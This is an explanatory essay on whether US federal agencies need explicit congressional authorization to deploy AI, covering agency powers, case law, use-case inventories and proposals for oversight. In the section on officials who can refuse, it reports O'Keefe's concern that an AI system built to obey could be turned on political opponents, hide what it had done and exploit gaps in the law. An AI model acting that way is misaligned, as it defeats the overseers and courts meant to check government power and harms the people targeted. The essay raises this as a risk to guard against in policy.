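# Does the US Executive Branch Need Explicit Authorization from Congress to Deploy AI?

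## What legal authority a federal agency needs, and what agencies do with AI

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarize documents, answer questions from the public, sort benefit claims, match faces against databases, and select people and firms to investigate. Most of that work rests on statutes that do not mention AI. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, the American chapter of a comparative survey of automated government decisions, report that no national legislation explicitly gives public authorities a legal basis for using AI. Presidents have instead issued executive orders on AI, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, has issued memoranda that bind the executive branch.

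Congress passed the AI in Government Act in 2020 and, two years later, the Advancing American AI Act. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in laws, orders and guidance as of July 2025. Agencies must, for example, list their AI uses every year, keep a chief AI officer and publish an AI strategy. But requiring an agency to list its AI systems does not obviously authorize it to deploy any particular one.

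There is an ongoing dispute over whether the executive branch needs explicit authorization to deploy AI, meaning a statute that names the AI system, or the kind of AI use, and permits it. The alternative is general authority, meaning a statute that grants power to run a program or an agency but doesn't mention AI. Deployment here means the government using AI in its own functions. Regulation of the AI that private companies build and sell falls under separate law.

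### Where an agency gets its power

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute or the Constitution gives it. An organic statute is a law that creates an agency or program and gives it its powers. For example, the Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and empowers it to make the rules "necessary in the public interest" to carry out the Act. Many organic statutes roughly follow this pattern, assigning a task, granting some specific powers, and including a broad clause that lets the agency fill in the rest.

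An agency that goes beyond its statute acts ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), and a court can set the action aside. In *City of Arlington v. Federal Communications Commission* (2013), two Texas cities challenged presumptive deadlines the FCC had set for local governments to rule on applications for wireless antennas, which were 90 days for an antenna on an existing tower and 150 days for anything else. The cities argued that the FCC had no power to interpret that part of the statute, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice Scalia's majority opinion rejected the idea that some questions about an agency's authority are fundamental and others mere detail. He wrote that Congress prescribes both agencies' power to act "and how they are to act", so an agency that misuses a real power acts ultra vires just as much as one that claims a power it never had. An agency that clearly has the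 power to deny claims could therefore still lose in court if its use of AI violates the statute's rules for how to deny them.

The FCC won *City of Arlington* because the Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even on how far the agency's own authority reached. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled that doctrine, known as Chevron deference after a 1984 case, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, particularly if the agency has read the law the same way for a long time. Congress can also still give an agency discretion outright, for instance by leaving a matter to whatever the Secretary finds "appropriate", and a judge then decides where the discretion ends and whether the agency stayed within it. But an agency that reads "the Commissioner shall determine"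 as leaving room for a machine-learning model must now persuade the court that this is the best reading, whereas before 2024 it could win by showing that the reading was reasonable.

Presidents have used executive orders to push agencies to adopt AI, so the limits on presidential power matter too. The usual starting point is the 1952 steel seizure case. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take control of steel mills to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. The Supreme Court ruled against him because, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him the authority.

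Lawyers mostly remember *Youngstown v. Sawyer* for Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by Congress's position on them. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authorization and the least when he acts against its express or implied will. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Jackson introduced the scheme as "somewhat over-simplified" (reprinted in Open Casebook).

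Congress may have authorized an agency's work without mentioning the software the agency uses to do it. Congress's silence about most government AI systems therefore isn't enough to place them in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight."

If the power to run a benefits program implies the power to choose its software, then Congress has implicitly authorized the software, and the president's authority to order agencies to adopt it is at its strongest. His authority is at its weakest if a privacy statute forbids the way a system pools personal data. The analysis under *Youngstown* therefore depends on the organic statutes and what they imply. *Youngstown* also involved very different facts. Truman took over private property, while a president who tells an office which software to use is managing the government's own work, at least until the software starts to affect people outside it.

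### Power and means

Most of the disagreement is about the distinction between a power and the means of exercising it. A power is the legal capacity to do something to somebody, such as deny a benefit, make an arrest or issue a binding rule. The means are the staff, forms, files and computers an agency uses to do it. Congress usually grants the power and leaves most of the means to the agency, and nobody thinks a clerk needs specific statutory permission to use a spreadsheet. If AI is only a means, general authority covers it. But some means do so much of the work of exercising an agency's power that choosing them starts to look like choosing who holds the power.

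The legal question is easy when an AI assistant only summarizes files. Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves its users about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A diplomat who reads a summary and then writes the cable is doing the same job faster. The question is a little harder when nobody reads more than the summary. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software from the data company Palantir to review and categorize incoming tips with commercial language models (FedScoop, 2026, *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*). The officer still decides what to do about a tip, but the model has shaped what the officer sees.

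The Social Security Administration has come fairly close to letting a model's score decide a claim. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman describe a model that reviews the medical history, treatment and findings in new disability claims to identify claimants who will probably qualify and whose evidence is readily available. At first, a human examiner and a medical expert both had to approve the award. From 2010, the agency's revised regulations let the examiner grant such a claim without the medical expert. The power to award disability benefits had not changed, but a high score now meant that one person could exercise it instead of two. The model worked only in the claimant's favor, which probably makes the example less troubling. Refusing claims because of a low score would rely on the same statutory power but raise a much harder question. The agency was more careful with appeals. It used predictions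 to move likely winners up the queue but did not show those predictions to the people deciding the cases.

The hardest case is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, that selects people for investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses a more limited tool, a fraud predictor that reads the annual filings of investment advisers who manage more than $25 million. It flags each filing as high, medium or low priority and explains the flag, and staff then choose whom to pursue. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. Every step might fall within some agency's existing power. O'Keefe worries that whoever controls the system could turn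 it on political opponents and leave allies alone, which is much harder to do through thousands of civil servants who may refuse.

In these examples, AI arguably remains a means as long as a human official signs, but that argument depends on keeping a human involved. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, said at an event in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staffing and contract cuts, and that AI tools would have to do the work and report back. He wanted the tools to have minimal privileges and to run on their own only with strong risk management and continuous monitoring, Will reports. An official at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop.

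### How much AI agencies use

Each covered agency must publish a use-case inventory, a yearly list of its AI uses. OMB's consolidated list for 2025, released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) gives a 69 percent increase from 2024, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 that Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman cite. *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (Government Executive, 2026) gives a 105 percent increase, from 1,757. The 69 percent figure is better because the 1,757 total looks like an earlier, less complete tally.

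The reported 70 percent increase in 2025 overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to report research uses it previously left out, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA in either year, growth comes to about 51 percent. Many entries are also not working systems. Global Government Forum, in *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half. Most of the others were still in preparation, and agencies had already retired roughly 9 percent of the whole list.

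The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, 447, followed by NASA, Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314). Much of this is office work, but Brookings found that 54 percent of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement and 45 percent of Veterans Affairs' entries support health and medical services. Agencies rated 445 uses, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact, OMB's label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of them. The number of comparable uses in 2024 was lower, at 351, but their share was higher, at 16.5 percent. The 2024 definition was broader, so the drop in share is weak evidence that agencies are using AI for less serious things.

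The inventory also leaves out many uses of AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, though GAO's auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at Defense for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). For many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies only to certify that the uses exist, unless they are high-impact and must be reported individually. This omits a lot of everyday use. FedScoop reported that, according to an OMB official, more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

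The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has coercive powers and is expanding its use of AI. Its January 2026 inventory lists 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). CBP accounts for 83 of the 238 and ICE for 51, nearly double ICE's total a year earlier. Counting only active uses, FedScoop found just over 200, up nearly 37 percent since July 2025. DHS rated 51 of those high-impact, about a quarter, which is twice the government-wide share. It decided that another 46 were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. One of these is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers generate leads from records such as warrants and rap sheets. DHS's reason was that the tool outputs only address data and is not a principal basis for any decision about a person.

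These lists depend on what agencies choose to enter. In February 2025 the department's inspector general reported that DHS had at first omitted 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system. Some systems are also listed, or fully described, late in their life. ICE began using a model called the Hurricane Score in February 2019. It rated, on a scale of one to five, how likely noncitizens living in the community were to abscond while their cases were pending. DHS listed it as retired in the update that FedScoop covered in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

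Some people in the dispute ask what the law already allows, while others ask what Congress should do. Someone can consistently think that a deployment is lawful today and that Congress should still step in. The first position is that general authority is enough, because a statute that gives an agency a job also lets it use AI to do that job, within the limits that other laws already set. The second is that Congress should set general rules for the government's use of AI. The third, which O'Keefe defends, is that Congress should approve high-risk deployments one by one and ban AI in those functions until it does.

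## The case that existing law already authorizes AI use

People who think agencies need no new statute argue that AI is a way to use powers Congress has already granted. Agencies moved from paper files to mainframes to websites largely under their existing powers, and on this view a machine-learning model is another change of equipment. A court can still review whether an official lawfully denied a claim, whatever software the official used.

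Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017) is an early academic defense of this position, and the executive branch operates on it. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster. He added that officials "retain their existing authorities and responsibilities" and did not purport to give them new ones.

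### Programs, departments, computers and money

The argument relies mainly on the statute that establishes a program. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must provide medical care, and its clinicians use AI to find and analyze nodules in lung cancer scans, according to the White House's April 2025 *Fact Sheet* on AI policy. No one would expect Congress to have named the software in the statute, just as it did not name the scanner.

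But an agency can use a tool only for work it has authority to do. GAO applied this rule in two decisions from 2000, summarized in its *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017). It found that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had no authority to pay for a program to buy guns from the public. Less than three months later, it found that the department's inspector general could pay for one, because the inspector general had authority to run a program against violent crime in public housing. By the same reasoning, an agency with power to investigate fraud can probably train a model to look for fraud, but buying a model doesn't give an agency that power.

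Department heads also have a general power over internal business under 5 U.S.C. § 301, which lets the head of an executive or military department make regulations for "the distribution and performance of its business" and for the use of its records. An instruction to staff to draft letters with a chatbot, or to sort incoming files with a classifier, fits fairly comfortably within those words. Agencies outside the departments, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, have to look to their own statutes for the same power.

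The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted § 301 narrowly in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler sued to stop a Defense Department agency from releasing the company's affirmative-action records. A criminal statute forbade federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the disclosure was "authorized by law", and the government argued that Labor Department regulations, resting partly on § 301, supplied the authorization. The Court unanimously disagreed. It traced § 301 to the first years of the Republic, when Congress let the heads of the early departments run their own offices, and called it a "housekeeping statute". Departments can use it to make rules about organization, procedure and practice, but not substantive rules, which change people's rights and obligations. So § 301 could probably justify a rule that examiners must run every file through a model, but not a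 rule that a low score disqualifies the claimant.

In another passage of *Chrysler*, more useful to agencies, the Court remarked that § 301 alone would offer hardly any standard for judging how a department uses its records. Courts don't review a decision when there is no legal standard to judge it by, but the Court could review the release of Chrysler's records because the criminal statute set limits. By the same reasoning, an agency's choice to run its own records through a model may be beyond review unless a privacy law or the program statute restricts how the agency may use them.

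In the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, Congress also made agency heads responsible for acquiring and managing information technology. The act's definition of that term includes software and equipment for the automatic analysis of data, which easily covers AI systems. However, the act covers purchases that are otherwise authorized by law, so it doesn't settle what an agency may do with the technology afterwards.

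An act of December 2020, printed in the U.S. Code under *Responsibility of Director*, addresses AI more directly. It created a program at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help agencies plan for and adopt new technology when they ask. The program's focus areas include artificial intelligence, cloud computing and contact centers. The act also provides that it does not "impair or otherwise affect the authority" that agencies already had by law. The program is due to end in December 2027.

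The remaining source of authority is the necessary-expense rule, which bears most directly on whether agencies need permission for each new tool. Since 1809, a federal statute has limited appropriations to the purposes for which Congress made them. Because Congress can't list every purchase, an appropriation for a purpose implies authority to pay for what is reasonably necessary to carry it out. GAO allows an expense under this rule if it contributes directly to the purpose of an appropriation or to an authorized function, no law prohibits it, and no other appropriation already provides for it. The agency needn't show that it would fail without the purchase, but it needs more than an official's opinion that the purchase is a good idea.

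GAO has applied the rule to technology as novel in its day as machine learning is now. In 1951 the Interior Department asked whether the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electric power in the Pacific Northwest, could pay for a study of artificial rainmaking over part of the Columbia River basin. Congress had never given Bonneville money for rainmaking, but GAO approved the expense because more rain in the dry season would mean more power to sell, and selling power was Bonneville's job. GAO has also let agencies spend general appropriations on new duties imposed by executive order, if the duties relate closely enough to the appropriation's purpose. An order to adopt AI in an existing program would seem to qualify.

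Saving money does not by itself satisfy the rule. The Federal Aviation Administration could build its own access roads, but GAO would not let it contribute to improving a county's road, although that would have been much cheaper. In 1962 GAO held that the State Department could not use money appropriated for extending and remodeling its building to construct a pneumatic tube link to the White House. An agency that justifies an AI system by its savings must therefore still show that the work falls within its appropriation. The rule also determines only whether the agency may pay for a model, and other law determines whether it may deny someone's claim because of the model's output.

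### The two AI statutes

Congress has dealt with the government's own use of AI most directly in the AI in Government Act, which it passed in 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act, which followed in 2022. Both cover executive departments, government corporations and independent regulators such as the FCC, but not the GAO or the Federal Election Commission. Only the 2022 act exempts the intelligence agencies.

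| Provision | What Congress required | Who has to act | End date in the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Center of Excellence (2020) | A GSA program to help agencies adopt AI | GSA | December 27, 2025 |
| Guidance (2020) | An OMB memorandum on buying and using AI, and a public plan from each agency to follow it | OMB and all covered agencies | Updates every two years into the mid-2030s |
| Homeland Security policies (2022) | Policies on buying and using AI that consider privacy and civil rights | Department of Homeland Security | None |
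| Contract safeguards (2022) | A means of ensuring that AI contracts protect privacy and government data | OMB | December 23, 2027 |
| Use-case inventories (2022) | Lists of current and planned AI uses | Covered agencies except Defense | About the start of 2028 |
| Pilots (2022) | Four new AI projects that link separate data sources | OMB, with the agencies involved | December 23, 2027 |

Neither act expressly permits agencies in general to use AI. According to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), the House took up the 2020 act as a bill "to authorize an AI Center of Excellence", an office at GSA. Congress wrote the rest of the text on the assumption that agencies would use AI. An agency could avoid writing a plan only by declaring that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Congress also told OMB to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI, and in 2022 it excluded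 ordinary commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, from its definition of an AI system. Congress would hardly have asked OMB to help agencies use more AI if its members had thought that agencies lacked the authority to use it.

The pilots come closest to an express grant of authority, because Congress ordered OMB to start them. They had to cover supply chains or logistics, as well as a second category that includes grants management and fraud in agency programs. But they had to comply with existing law, including privacy law, so the act gave agencies no new power over people or their data.

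The two acts therefore assume that agencies already have authority to use AI and do not grant it, so agencies don't lose that authority when the provisions lapse. OMB's statutory duty to require inventories will expire around the start of 2028 unless Congress extends it, but agencies could keep using AI after that.

A court could reasonably treat the acts as evidence that Congress saw nothing improper in agencies using AI. But they are weak evidence about any particular use. Congress passed the first inside an omnibus spending law and the second inside the annual defense bill, and neither addresses AI agents that choose whom to investigate or models that deny benefits.

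### What courts won't examine

Courts mostly judge an agency's decision and its stated reasons, and seldom ask how officials reached the decision. The main authority is *United States v. Morgan* (1941), in which agents at a livestock market challenged the rates the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services. The trial court let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary about how closely he had studied the record and how he had consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held that this was improper. Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom lawyers may not question in that way. Judge Donald Russell of the Fourth Circuit appeals court later wrote that courts had consistently followed *Morgan*. The main exception, which the Supreme Court set out in 1971, allows such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

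A claimant who can't ask how an official weighed a colleague's memo probably can't ask how the official weighed a model's score either, which helps agencies that use AI.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because Frankfurter was protecting a person's deliberation, whereas lawyers can inspect records of a model's inputs and error rates without questioning anybody. The Court's 1936 decision in the same litigation also creates a problem for agencies. It held that subordinates may sift and analyze evidence but that the official who decides must consider it. An official who approves a model's output without looking at the evidence may well break that rule, and the 1941 decision makes it hard for a claimant to find out.

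*Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) limits the procedures judges can add to those in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had faulted the procedures behind a rule on nuclear waste. As the Court restated the holding in *Chrysler*, judges may require procedures beyond the APA's only in "extraordinary circumstances", although agencies are free to offer more. The APA doesn't require an algorithmic audit or an impact assessment, so a judge generally can't require an agency to do one before deploying a model just because the judge thinks it would be good procedure.

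The U.S. Supreme Court also said in *Chrysler* that courts must enforce the procedures the APA does contain. The Labor Department's disclosure regulations failed partly because the department issued them without first publishing a proposal and inviting public comment.

### The cost of asking first

Supporters also argue that requiring explicit authorization would slow public services and preserve human decisions that are worse than AI's. Trump administration officials have made the argument about delay. The White House promised that accountability for AI would "mirror the existing process for using government IT" without new layers of approval, and it wanted agencies' chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates". Besides the lung scans, its examples of government AI use were the Justice Department's analysis of the drug market and a NASA rover that navigates Mars with limited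 direction from Earth. It gave no figures for how much AI had improved any of them.

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), about administrative law in general, that lawyers keep adding procedures to make agencies more legitimate, and that these procedures make agencies less able to do their jobs. Coglianese and Alicia Lai argued in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that because human officials get tired, have biases and often can't explain their own reasoning, the fair question is whether a digital system would do better than the people now making the decision. The answer varies by system. Social Security's model for spotting strong disability claims, which let one examiner approve claims that had needed two people, plausibly helped claimants.

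Agencies have been slow to meet the modest AI requirements Congress has set so far, which gives some support to the worry about delay. In December 2020 Congress gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on AI, and OMB issued its memorandum in March 2024. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about meeting existing AI requirements, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four. Requiring a statute for every system would probably be slower still, since the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory alone outnumber the laws Congress has usually passed in a recent two-year term.

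These numbers are a good argument against a separate law for each system, but a poor one against a single law covering a whole category of uses. OMB's missed deadline could also be a reason for Congress to write requirements with consequences attached.

In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, signed an executive order for a pilot in which AI agents look for contradictions and redundancies in the state's rules and suggest new wording. Virginia was the first state to use AI agents to streamline its regulations, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* Earlier that year Youngkin had vetoed a bill to regulate high-risk AI systems.

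State agencies have to approve whatever the system proposes, so the order arguably changed only how they find regulations to revise. Colin Raby, one of the first AI specialists on congressional staff, compared the system to a research assistant. He had once used AI to check a pesticide label against a state's research and found a mistake, which the state admitted.

Virginia's program is a favorable example because nobody loses a benefit when software flags a redundant sentence. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the newspaper that lawmakers might one day regulate AI that decides who gets legal immigration status, who goes to prison or who gets public housing. She did not expect such rules in the United States anytime soon.

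### Silence and consent

Opponents answer that Congress did not consent to automated government just because old statutes don't mention it. They argue that the legislators who wrote the benefit, tax and immigration laws assumed people would carry them out, and that this assumption limited the powers they granted. Examiners and investigators cost money, notice odd cases and sometimes refuse instructions. Congress could grant broad investigative powers partly because no agency could afford to use them on everybody. An agency that automates the work removes that limit without a vote in Congress.

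On this argument, the older sources of authority provide little evidence of what Congress would have wanted. Section 301 descends from rules for running the offices of the first departments. GAO and its predecessors developed the necessary-expense rule in decisions about purchases such as an iron fence for a monument to George Washington and guns to shoot woodpeckers that were damaging power lines.

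Opponents could also use an exception in the 1927 statement of the necessary-expense rule. Under it, an agency has no implied authority for an expense if earlier appropriation acts make clear that Congress pays for that kind of expense only by express authority. If Congress approves AI projects one at a time, it might seem that every other project needs approval too.

GAO's decisions on fairs suggest that the exception is narrow. Congress has sometimes passed laws specifically for federal participation in an exposition, such as the 1968 HemisFair in San Antonio, but GAO has still let agencies exhibit at other fairs under general authority when doing so furthered their statutory purposes. By the same reasoning, a law that requires four AI pilots does not forbid an agency from running a fifth.

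The main reply is that Congress writes statutes in general terms so that it doesn't have to amend them whenever technology changes. If agencies could use only the tools their statutes mention, they could not have adopted computers. Congress has also addressed AI since 2020. Claimants keep the same rights when agencies automate decisions, so wrongfully denying a claim is still unlawful.

This reply is convincing for software that helps officials do what they already did. It's weaker when a statute names the person who must decide, because then the statute isn't silent. It's also weaker when the concern is scale. People who lose a benefit can appeal, but people whom an agency investigates and never charges usually have no decision to challenge, and they may not know that a model selected them.

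## The case that Congress should act first: general rules or approval of each deployment

Even people who face criminal charges will struggle to prove that a model singled them out for political reasons. Partly because courts offer so little help afterwards, some lawyers want Congress to set terms before agencies deploy AI, but they disagree about how. O'Keefe wants Congress to approve the riskiest systems one at a time. Others want a single statute that requires every agency to test its AI, tell people when AI affected a decision about them, and give them a way to challenge that decision.

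### Approving one system at a time

Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress would first list what he calls Protected Use Cases, the government functions in which AI could most endanger the constitutional order. He suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and the use of the military inside the United States, though he doesn't offer a complete list. Many agencies would have no functions on the list. Congress would then forbid agencies to use AI in the listed functions unless a statute explicitly allowed it. He compares this default prohibition to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular armed forces from enforcing domestic law without express permission from Congress or the Constitution.

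The same statute would contain two standing exceptions. One would cover kinds of AI that are unlikely to cause the harms he worries about, such as narrow AI (systems built for a limited task), which he doesn't expect to replace civil servants on a destabilizing scale. The other would let agencies develop and test systems for the listed functions, since otherwise they would have nothing to show Congress. He wants Congress to fund this work generously, partly because companies might not build prototypes that Congress could later reject. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who willfully helped them. He compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

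During a system's development, executive branch officials would brief the relevant congressional committees and ask which tests they wanted to see. When the system was ready, the executive branch would send Congress a report on its models, safeguards and test results, which could also set out who may operate the system and for what purposes. Congress could then bargain over conditions, such as an expiry date, regular reports, or a clause that voids the approval if the agency drops a required safeguard. It could allow a small deployment first and a larger one later. It could also let the agency make some changes without asking, such as security fixes, and forbid others, such as adapting the software to riskier work. Both houses would then vote on an ordinary bill for the president to sign. The law would permit only that deployment, and the ban would still apply to every other system.

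Because each approval would be an ordinary law, O'Keefe concedes that Congress can't dictate the scope of later approvals. A future Congress could approve everything an agency wants in one sentence. An approval would also be harder to withdraw than to refuse, because either house can block a new system by declining to pass the bill, but taking back an approval would require another law, which the president could veto. Expiry dates therefore matter more than O'Keefe's brief mention of them suggests. If approvals lapse after a few years, the president has to ask Congress again.

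### Officials who can refuse

The proposal rests partly on the claim that civil servants can refuse unlawful orders and have good reasons to. O'Keefe points out that they have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system built to obey orders would not fear prosecution or worry about its next job, and it could hide what it had done. He also argues that a corrupt official can do only limited damage, while one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The design of such a system would matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate has to confirm. The Senate doesn't have time to confirm every federal employee, but it could plausibly examine a handful of very powerful systems.

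In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter hypothesize more broadly that better AI will strengthen the executive branch at the expense of Congress and the courts unless new policies prevent it.

It is hard to measure how much officials' power to refuse protects the public. For years the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and its staff kept the program running. A contractor, Edward Snowden, disclosed it to the public in June 2013. The episode suggests that most employees go along with a program their superiors call lawful, but also that one person can expose it. Fewer people would be able to do that if AI systems did most of the work.

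O'Keefe's other main argument is that Congress can't write rules for every choice that goes into an AI system. He has argued elsewhere that the government should use only AI that follows the law, but a capable system could follow the law and still exploit its gaps. AI companies face a similar problem when they write the documents that shape their models' behavior, so they combine a few absolute prohibitions with descriptions of good character. Congress could hardly define good character in a statute, but he thinks it could judge whether a particular system has it, much as senators judge a nominee's record and temperament.

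The comparison with nominees is a bit generous. Senators can review a nominee's whole career, but the main evidence about a new AI system would be tests, many of them run by the agency that wants to use it.

Someone has to make these design choices, though, and Congress mostly doesn't now. Goodwin and Salem (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare about a dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic, argue that dependence on private AI moves policymaking out of Congress and the civil service and into procurement contracts, in which the public has no say.

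### Police methods that no legislature approved

Lawyers made similar arguments about the police before agencies had language models. In *Democratic Policing*, Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015) define policing as the use of force or surveillance on people in the United States, which covers the NSA as well as a county sheriff. They observe that police forces work under broad and very old grants of power to enforce the criminal law. For example, the FBI relies on a statute that lets the attorney general appoint officials to "detect and prosecute crimes against the United States." The legislators who wrote such laws could not have imagined drones or bulk data collection. Friedman and Ponomarenko argue that an agency needs new authorization whenever the old grant doesn't plausibly cover what the agency now does.

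They also explain why the police have mostly escaped such a requirement. The usual rulemaking procedures apply when an agency changes people's rights or duties, but police officially only enforce existing criminal law. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Chrysler* between a department's own procedure and the public's rights. Legislators also don't want to be blamed if they restrict the police and crime then rises.

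Utah's courts went further in two decisions about Sims, a driver state police caught at a roadblock with a kilo of cocaine. The highway patrol had statutory power to regulate traffic on all the state's roads, and nothing in the Utah code forbade roadblocks, so the state could make essentially the argument that general authority is enough. In 1992 the Utah Supreme Court refused to read such broad language as a power to stop drivers without suspicion. The courts excluded the cocaine as evidence in both the criminal case and a civil tax case. In a similar case in 1987, the Oregon Supreme Court held that agencies need "explicit authority from outside the executive branch" before they search or seize.

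These cases support advance authorization for some uses of AI but not all. Police at a roadblock seize every driver who reaches it, including the innocent ones. An agency that uses a model to search records it already holds seizes nobody, and a court might well treat the search as another form of detective work. The Utah and Oregon decisions also bind only those states.

Federal courts have been less demanding, although Friedman and Ponomarenko find some support in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). A statute left passports to the discretion of the secretary of state, but the Supreme Court held that it didn't authorize him to refuse one to a citizen for being a communist. The Court said it would read delegated powers narrowly where they restrict a constitutional right such as travel. In 1989, however, the Court upheld two drug-testing programs on the same day, one based on published regulations with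 a strong factual record and the other on an executive decision with no record. Friedman and Ponomarenko think the Court should have treated the two programs differently, because upholding both gave agencies no reason to seek public approval.

Friedman (2022), in *Lawless Surveillance*, notes that constitutional protection against searches barely covers mass data collection, because people expose the information in public or hand it to companies. He argues that courts already require a sound regulatory scheme in nearly every other setting where the government collects personal information, and should therefore invalidate bulk collection that no legislature has authorized and regulated. Legislatures that want the surveillance would then have to write rules for it. Friedman and Citron (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, draw the same lesson from the NSA's phone records program and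 call legislative authorization "essential".

O'Keefe's ban works in much the same way, except that Congress would impose it by statute, so no court would have to accept a new constitutional theory. The two proposals differ on who may lift the ban. Friedman and Ponomarenko would accept an agency rule made through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal and considers public responses. That would spare Congress a lot of work, but the agency would be authorizing itself, which both the Oregon court's standard and O'Keefe's would rule out.

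Ponomarenko has since changed her mind about police rulemaking. In *Rethinking Police Rulemaking* (2019), she argues that public comment on proposed rules isn't a good way to govern police departments, and that permanent administrative bodies should regulate them on the public's behalf.

### Agencies that don't understand their software

Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron make a different argument in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They start from the usual justification for agency power, that the world is too complicated for Congress to govern in detail, so it hands power to bodies with expertise and the flexibility to adapt. They argue that an agency gives up both when it relies on software its officials can't explain or adjust. If officials are only going to run a vendor's program, Calo and Citron remark, Congress could buy the program itself.

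Their main example comes from Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set the hours of care for disabled people on Medicaid. The system cut the care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how it worked and often lacked the expertise to find its errors.

Calo and Citron acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Their cases came to light through lawsuits, so they probably represent the worst systems, and most involve state agencies. The software also relied on fixed rules or scores and could not account for unusual cases. Today's language models can respond to the details of a file and write out reasons, so the complaint about rigidity applies less to them. The complaint that officials don't understand the system still holds, because a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its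 answer.

Calo and Citron argue that agencies should buy a tool only if it strengthens the expertise and judgment that justify the agencies' power, though they admit that the line would be hard to draw. They do not ask for a ban or for congressional approval of each system, and they blame much of the problem on legislatures that underfund agencies. Congress could write their test into a general statute that covers both benefit systems and criminal investigations.

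### One set of rules for every agency

The case for general rules starts with the people affected by government decisions. Data & Society (2025), a research institute, warned a congressional committee that unchecked federal use of AI would do large-scale harm and leave people no recourse. It wanted the committee to hold agencies to procurement law and best practices when developing and introducing AI.

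Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a more theoretical reason for general rules. He argues that people accept power when they can see who made the rules, understand the reasons and have decisions reviewed, and that accuracy alone won't persuade them. His remedies include published rulebooks, reasons in plain language and impartial review with deadlines. An agency could provide all of these without Congress voting on each system.

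The most developed bill of this kind is H.R. 7532, which the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, chaired by James Comer, approved in 2024. The committee's report, *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), includes the text. The bill would have required agencies to notify people when AI decided something about them or "substantively and meaningfully" informed the decision. Agencies would also have had to adjust their appeals processes so that, where appropriate, a person could get a review independent of the AI system. The bill's stated purposes included regular testing and a way to switch off systems that performed badly.

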